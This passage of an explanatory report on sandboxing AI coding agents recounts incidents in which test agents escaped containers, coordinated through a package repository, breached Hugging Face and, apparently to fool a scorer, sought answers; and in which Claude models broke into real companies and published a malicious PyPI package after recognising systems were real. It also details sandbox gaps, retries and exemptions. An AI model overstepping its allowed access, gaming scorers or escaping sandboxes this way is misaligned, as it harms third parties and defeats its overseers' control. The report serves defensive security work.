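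The test overstates what would happen in a well-run company because its network has deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Many small teams have networks like this, and a coding agent on Alice's workstation already has that access.

AISI also told the models to attack and gave them the connections to do it, so the results measure the models' ability to attack, not how often they would try. They are most useful for deciding whether to restrict file access or network access. An agent that can break into machines through software flaws doesn't need Alice's SSH key, so hiding the key protects less than it would against a simple script. Only restricting the agent's network connections would keep it off the other computers entirely. Restricting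 where it can write files on the first computer would have almost no effect.

Telling agents what is out of bounds is a poor substitute for that limit. In an AISI test that began on 25 July 2026, agents had to break into three connected simulated environments, and the prompt put several systems off limits. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope, all inside the simulation. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them and another laboratory's models for the rest.

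### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

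Each agent had its own container, with no direct connection to the internet or to the other agents. They all installed software from one internal package repository, a copy of a product called Artifactory, which became their way out of this isolation.

#### From notes to an attack

The trouble had begun in May, during training, when an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. In late June, agents took administrator control of the repository, and by 4 July they had overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the login that the agents had shared and blocked the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and set up a new message board.

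METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To post on the board, an agent needed only the permissions for installing packages.

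Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198. OpenAI thinks the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

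The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the public internet, and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and collected more credentials, including some for its private network. They went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

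#### Which restriction failed

The agents crossed from one organisation to another through a package repository, an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, and other people's credentials. Restricting their file access would have made little difference, because they found the first credentials online.

Separate machines didn't stop the agents either. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that held their containers. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, as Claude Code's sandbox also does. The agent got out through Artifactory instead, an approved service that had its own internet access.

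On 19 July, in later tests, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container, take over the server running it, and move to other OpenAI systems. A virtual machine is safer than a container against this kind of flaw because it doesn't share the server's kernel, and OpenAI has since required a microVM for this kind of work. A microVM connected to the same Artifactory would still have left the main route open. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from that environment and now enforces network limits in two independent places.

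A company's internal package mirror creates a similar arrangement. Alice would put the mirror on her agent's allowlist without much thought, since it belongs to the company and installs fail without it. But the mirror can connect to the internet and accepts requests from every colleague's agent. It would be safer if agents could download packages but not upload them, each session had its own login, and the mirror could connect only to the registries it copies.

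#### Late detection

OpenAI had early warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the staff on call traced it to agents using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

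Even a day's warning helps only if someone acts on it, and this attack spread across several groups of servers overnight.

#### How far the case applies to coding agents

The agents had been asked to attack software, many had impossible tasks, and the main model was a research prototype. An agent fixing a bug for Alice has much less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox. In preliminary experiments after the event, OpenAI found that with Codex's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. However, this result comes from the company's own test, and a sandbox would still need to stop the remaining attempts.

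The published accounts also have limits as evidence. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. Their counts of agents and messages come from data they examined themselves, but they did not check OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

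### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

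#### A real company with the target's name

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the fictional company and found a real one whose website had the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model continued after recognising that the system was real.

#### A package that ran on 15 systems

In its test environment, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

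One of those systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which hadn't known the company existed. Claude then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems.

#### A search of 9,000 targets

An internal research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it identified the system as real and unrelated to the test.

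#### What would have prevented them

All three incidents began with an open network connection. In the first and third, Claude got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic faults. In the second, it used a package registry first and stolen credentials afterward. The only restriction on Claude's side that would have prevented all three, including the upload to PyPI, was a network limit enforced by the test environment.

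The tests already ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. In Prasakis's terms, they had a south boundary, which protected Anthropic, but no north boundary to protect everyone else. A developer who moves an agent into a virtual machine but leaves its network open also protects only their own systems, perhaps without realizing it.

The prompt's statement that Claude had no internet access may have made matters worse. Because Claude had been told it was in a closed simulation, it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it wasn't.

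The security company could also have limited the damage. A computer used to run unknown packages shouldn't hold credentials for other systems, and it needs very few outside connections. The same applies to a build server that installs whatever packages a project lists.

The rate of six runs in 141,006 doesn't show how likely an agent with an open connection is to attack someone, because Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and doesn't say how many actually had it. The models were also working without the monitoring that customers' versions have. Detection was poor, however. Anthropic found the breaches in late July, and the two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed them.

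### Home directories, shares and removable drives

None of the agents' routes described here went through another person's home directory, a mounted team folder or a removable drive. This is weak evidence that such routes would be safe, because OpenAI's agents each had their own container and so presumably lacked the colleagues' home directories and USB sticks that an agent could try on a developer's workstation.

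Once agents had high-level access at Hugging Face, they started a container with the underlying server's whole disk mounted, which let them reach files outside the container. Access to the Docker control socket carries the same danger.

Artifactory was the closest thing to the team share. Every agent could leave something there for the others to find, which let the compromise outlast the session that caused it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access.

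The messages mattered as much as the stolen keys, and OpenAI lists them among the causes of the incident because they drew agents away from their assigned tasks. Ordinary text in a shared place can therefore change what an agent does, even if no one runs a planted program. A README on the team share could do the same, which is a reason to block agents from reading the share as well as writing to it.

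## Whether the restrictions hold and what they cost

A rule that hides the team's shared folder works only if it applies to every program that tries to open files there. Most sandboxes cover only some of a coding agent's tools, and they can also fail to start or let a command run outside them. Restrictions that get in the way of work also protect less, because people turn the sandbox off.

### What runs outside the sandbox

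Claude Code, Zed (a code editor with its own agent) and Kilo (an agent for VS Code and the command line) all use Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, but according to the vendors' documentation, they apply these sandboxes to different things.

| | Anthropic's Claude Code | Zed | Kilo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | No |
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Built-in file tools | Outside | Outside | Writes inside, reads unrestricted |
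| Built-in web fetching | Outside | Approved hosts only | Approved hosts only, unless the user opens the network |
| MCP servers | Local servers outside | Outside | Servers outside, but the agent can't call their tools while the network is restricted |
| Hooks and extensions | Outside | Outside | Plugin hooks outside |
| Language servers | Outside | Outside | The agent can't query them while the network is restricted |

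If Alice turns on only Claude Code's sandbox, a shell command can't change `/mnt/team/build.sh`, but Claude's Edit tool still can if the permission rules allow it. Kilo's sandbox blocks the edit too, because Kilo's file tools write through a sandboxed process. But Kilo can't run notebooks or start background processes while its sandbox is on, because those don't yet run inside it.

Language servers analyse code while someone edits it, for example to underline errors, and some run code from the project to do so. Zed warns that the Rust language server can run code the agent has just written, outside the sandbox and without anyone typing a command. It suggests disabling language servers that work this way. Zed's sandbox also doesn't cover other companies' agents running inside the editor, so those need their own sandboxes.

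On Windows, Zed's sandbox works only in WSL. Its guarantee is weaker for projects stored on a Windows drive, because Zed can't ensure that an approved path there keeps leading to the same file. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this weakness in testing, but storing the project in WSL's Linux filesystem avoids it.

Vendors have also had to fix published flaws in their sandboxes, and Anthropic says Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

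### When the sandbox can't start

If a user moves to a new Linux laptop and forgets to install Bubblewrap, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is set on that laptop. Zed may also run commands without a sandbox, with a warning in the command's output. Kilo blocks the affected tool and shows the reason.

Whether an agent runs in a sandbox can also depend on the model. When Cursor, another code editor with an agent, introduced its sandbox, some models didn't support it. With those models, the editor went back to approving commands from a list, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*.

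Kilo's approach stops work until someone fixes the problem, but it is the safest because a warning is easy to miss in a long session. With the other agents, Alice can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a harmless file in her home directory, which should fail. If Claude then offers to retry outside the sandbox, she should refuse, because a retry there wouldn't test the sandbox.

### Retries and exemptions

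When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the retry, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the retry runs without a prompt.

An older permission rule can also let the retry run without a prompt. If Alice allowed every `npm run` command so that Claude could run tests without asking, Anthropic says the rule also covers those commands outside the sandbox, where they run with her full access. She can turn retries off, or add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which restores the prompt even in auto and `bypassPermissions` modes.

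Her original rule is weak evidence that she wanted this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Kilo asks for approval every time a command needs to run outside its sandbox, whatever the user has allowed before. But the sandbox makes `.git` read-only, so every commit has to run outside it, with unrestricted file and network access for the whole command. A developer who commits often will see the prompt many times a day and may stop reading it.

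Zed lets the agent request limited extra access, such as to one host or one folder, and the agent has to give a reason. A build that needs a cache folder can then use it without also getting access to the team share. The user can grant the request once, for the current conversation, or permanently. Users can also approve running a command without a sandbox.

An exempted command runs outside the sandbox every time. Claude Code compares each exemption with the text of the whole command line, and every command in a chain has to match. Anthropic advises allowing the missing folder or host first, and exempting a tool only if that doesn't work.

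Some of the tools that need exemptions are among those most useful to an attacker. On macOS, `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may fail to verify secure connections inside the sandbox. Anthropic's usual remedy is to run them outside it, where they have access to the user's stored credentials. Because these tools manage code repositories and cloud servers, a broad exemption can let a compromise spread to other machines, which the sandbox was meant to prevent. Exempting a single subcommand rather than the whole tool gives an attacker less access.

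### Administrator locks and repository settings

An organisation can deliver Claude Code settings that developers can't override. Anthropic's example configuration turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

Locks work differently for lists, because Claude Code combines the organisation's list with the developer's. Alice could therefore add a rule that reopens a folder her company has hidden. The company can prevent this with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for network hosts. But Claude Code has no such lock for exempted commands or extra writable folders, so she could still make `/mnt/team` writable. For paths that Claude should never touch, the University of Vermont recommends a deny rule in the managed permission settings, which users can't override.

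Alice can always work around these locks by opening an ordinary terminal, so they do little against a determined developer. They are more useful against settings that come with a project.

A repository can contain its own agent settings. If those settings could loosen the sandbox, anyone able to change the code could also loosen the restrictions on agents that work on it. For example, a compromised agent on Bob's laptop might add a setting to the team's repository that exempts a command from the sandbox. After Alice pulled the change, her agent could run that command outside the sandbox, which would spread the compromise to her account.

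Kilo's rule against this is that a project can only tighten the sandbox. The project can turn the sandbox on or the network off, but it can't add hosts or writable folders.

In Claude Code, a project can never turn off file isolation, but its exemptions normally apply. They stop applying when the sandbox is "admin-required", which happens if someone disables unsandboxed retries in the managed settings or with the `--settings` option at startup. Disabling them in `~/.claude/settings.json`, as Alice did in her rule set, isn't enough. Before opening an unfamiliar project, she should read its `.claude` settings or pass her own settings with `--settings`.

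### What vendors treat as their responsibility

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), written for the security company NCC Group, compares Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as of May 2026. Claude Code relied on permission rules by default, while Cursor's editor on macOS used the Seatbelt sandbox from the start. Codex separated the limits on what a command can do from the rules for when the agent must ask permission. Plaskett also found that the desktop and command-line versions of these products can have very different controls, so a team can't assume that a setting tested in one applies in the other.

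It was hard to tell which attacks the vendors would regard as flaws. Plaskett counts a command that runs outside a sandbox that should contain it as a breach of a security boundary, and an action that skips a required approval as a security risk. But if a user picks a mode that skips permission checks, the product is working as intended, because the vendor has documented the danger.

By that standard, users are mostly responsible for dealing with the fallbacks and exemptions described here. They are documented behaviour, so the vendor may never fix them.

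### Tools, setup and shared folders

Restrictions break some tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, the file-watching program `watchman` doesn't work, which can make the JavaScript test runner `jest` hang unless it is run with `--no-watchman`. `git checkout` can fail if it has to replace a protected file, and then someone has to run it outside the sandbox. Kilo's sandbox doesn't support Git over SSH.

Setup can require administrator rights. On Linux, Claude Code needs the sandboxing tool Bubblewrap and the networking tool `socat`. Kilo can use its own copy of Bubblewrap. On Ubuntu, only an administrator can install the security profile that Bubblewrap may need, though according to Zed, Ubuntu 25.04 and later include it. Developers without administrator rights often work on shared or company-managed computers, where a compromise could affect many other people. The administrator should install the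 sandbox for everyone on those computers.

Some work also belongs on a shared drive. If Alice's test results have to go to `/mnt/team/results`, she can make that one folder writable, as Kilo's sample configuration does by adding a single folder for shared output. She should check that nobody runs programs from the folder.

A narrow rule doesn't help if the task is to repair `build.sh`, because the agent has to change a file that others run. Alice can copy the script into her workspace, let the agent edit the copy, and read the changes before putting it back on the share.

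### How restrictions affect task success

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect agents' performance. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The table leaves out seven tasks that were impossible under the strictest policy and gives the results for the other 82.

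| Policy | Limits on the agent | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None; it runs as root | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Non-root | It runs as an ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Strict | As above, with about 200 allowed domains, writes only in a few folders and tighter privilege limits | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

About three-quarters of the drop in success came from losing root access. Alice's agent already runs as an ordinary user, so the last two rows are the fairer comparison for her, and they differ by 1.8 percentage points. Her agent's success rate could fall further if it has been relying on `sudo`.

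The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Over all 89 tasks, the strict policy lowered the success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 points compared with no restrictions, and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Davidovich and colleagues don't treat the results as a ranking because they ran only three attempts per task.

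The agents' success rate fell mainly on tasks where the usual solution no longer worked. On the 50 tasks where Terminal-Bench's own solution still passed under the strict policy, the rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before adopting a sandbox, a team can therefore run its normal build and tests inside it. If they pass, the agent's success rate will probably fall only slightly.

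The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the overhead came from building workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. A short explanation, like the one the cluster project adds to its agents' instructions, might have avoided some of this work. The few milliseconds that Sandlock adds to a command are trivial compared with the workarounds.

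Under the strict policy, write limits affected fewer runs than network limits did. Of the 2,051 runs with usable records, 500 included a blocked connection and 158 a blocked file operation. The policy allowed reads, so the study can't show how blocking them would affect agents' work. It also didn't test whether the policy would stop an attack. Terminal-Bench gives agents root access in a container, which suits tasks that involve installing software. The policy may interfere less with tasks such as fixing a bug in a project that already builds.

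### Anthropic's 84% figure

Sandboxes can also save time, because the agent doesn't have to ask permission for every command. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal use.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, what work they were doing or how it made the comparison. Its employees know the product well and may have set up their sandboxes more carefully than most customers would. Claude Code also asked for permission before running most commands at the time, but a second model now makes many of those decisions by default, so a sandbox has fewer prompts left to remove.

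The figure counts interruptions. It doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many tasks the agent finished, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, so it isn't enough to justify the word "safely".

Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two results suggest that a sandbox can greatly reduce interruptions, but they can't show which sandbox is better, since one is a count of prompts and the other a count of stops, in different products.

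### How many developers use a sandbox

In Prasakis's survey, 38% of coding-agent users were using an isolation tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 203 developers in August and September 2026, in which 53% said they restricted their agent's access. That could mean a sandbox, a permission rule or a limited account, so the higher figure doesn't show that sandbox use has risen. In the same survey, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and only 20% logged or audited what the agent did.

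Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve actions this way. Among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices, 70% did so, against 43% of those who had not. That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

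Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more independence didn't compensate with more safeguards, so the people with the most to gain from a sandbox may be no more likely to have one. The study relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and can't establish causation. Still, the answers suggest that an approval prompt is weak protection when a command needs access outside the sandbox.

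One experienced developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) calls running agents in a sandbox the only credible solution, but doesn't always use one. The developer often runs agents without approvals when confident that no malicious instructions can reach them, and doesn't trust the agents' built-in sandboxes because their documentation isn't convincing enough.

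### Strict or permissive defaults

Supporters of strict defaults argue that most people never change a setting, and Microsoft's experience with AutoRun suggests the same. If agents can read files by default, Alice's keys stay exposed until she learns she can hide them.

Supporters of permissive defaults answer that people who can't do their work will turn the sandbox off entirely. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user calls the sandbox "just a useless obstacle" for cloud command-line tools and integration tests, and asks Cursor to remove it. A sandbox that allows unrestricted reads but stays on would at least protect the team's build script.

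Supporters of a strict default can best reply that this complaint concerns tools that log in to other systems. If the default lets Amazon's command-line tool use Alice's credentials, a malicious package can use them too. Making narrow exceptions easy, as Zed does, would be better than loosening the default for everyone.

Supporters of looser restrictions can reply that exceptions depend on user approval, and Wu and colleagues found that people often approve requests without looking at them. If a strict sandbox repeatedly prompts for approval, the agent could end up with wide access anyway after the user has clicked "always allow" enough times.

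Settling the dispute requires knowing how many people would switch off a strict sandbox and how many would tighten a permissive one, which none of these surveys measured. Prasakis found a few people who had stopped using an isolation tool, but too few to settle the question. A vendor could get a better answer by giving two groups of new users different defaults and counting how many in each group still had the sandbox on a month later.

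The real conflict is over the network and Alice's own home directory, because hiding Bob's files or a USB stick rarely breaks a build.

Vendors could also keep a few limits in place when users turn the rest off. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends this for any mode that skips approvals. One of the agents, Hermes, still blocks twelve patterns of dangerous commands in that mode. Limits enforced by the operating system would be stronger than matching the text of commands. For example, the operating system could always keep other users' files and shared folders read-only.
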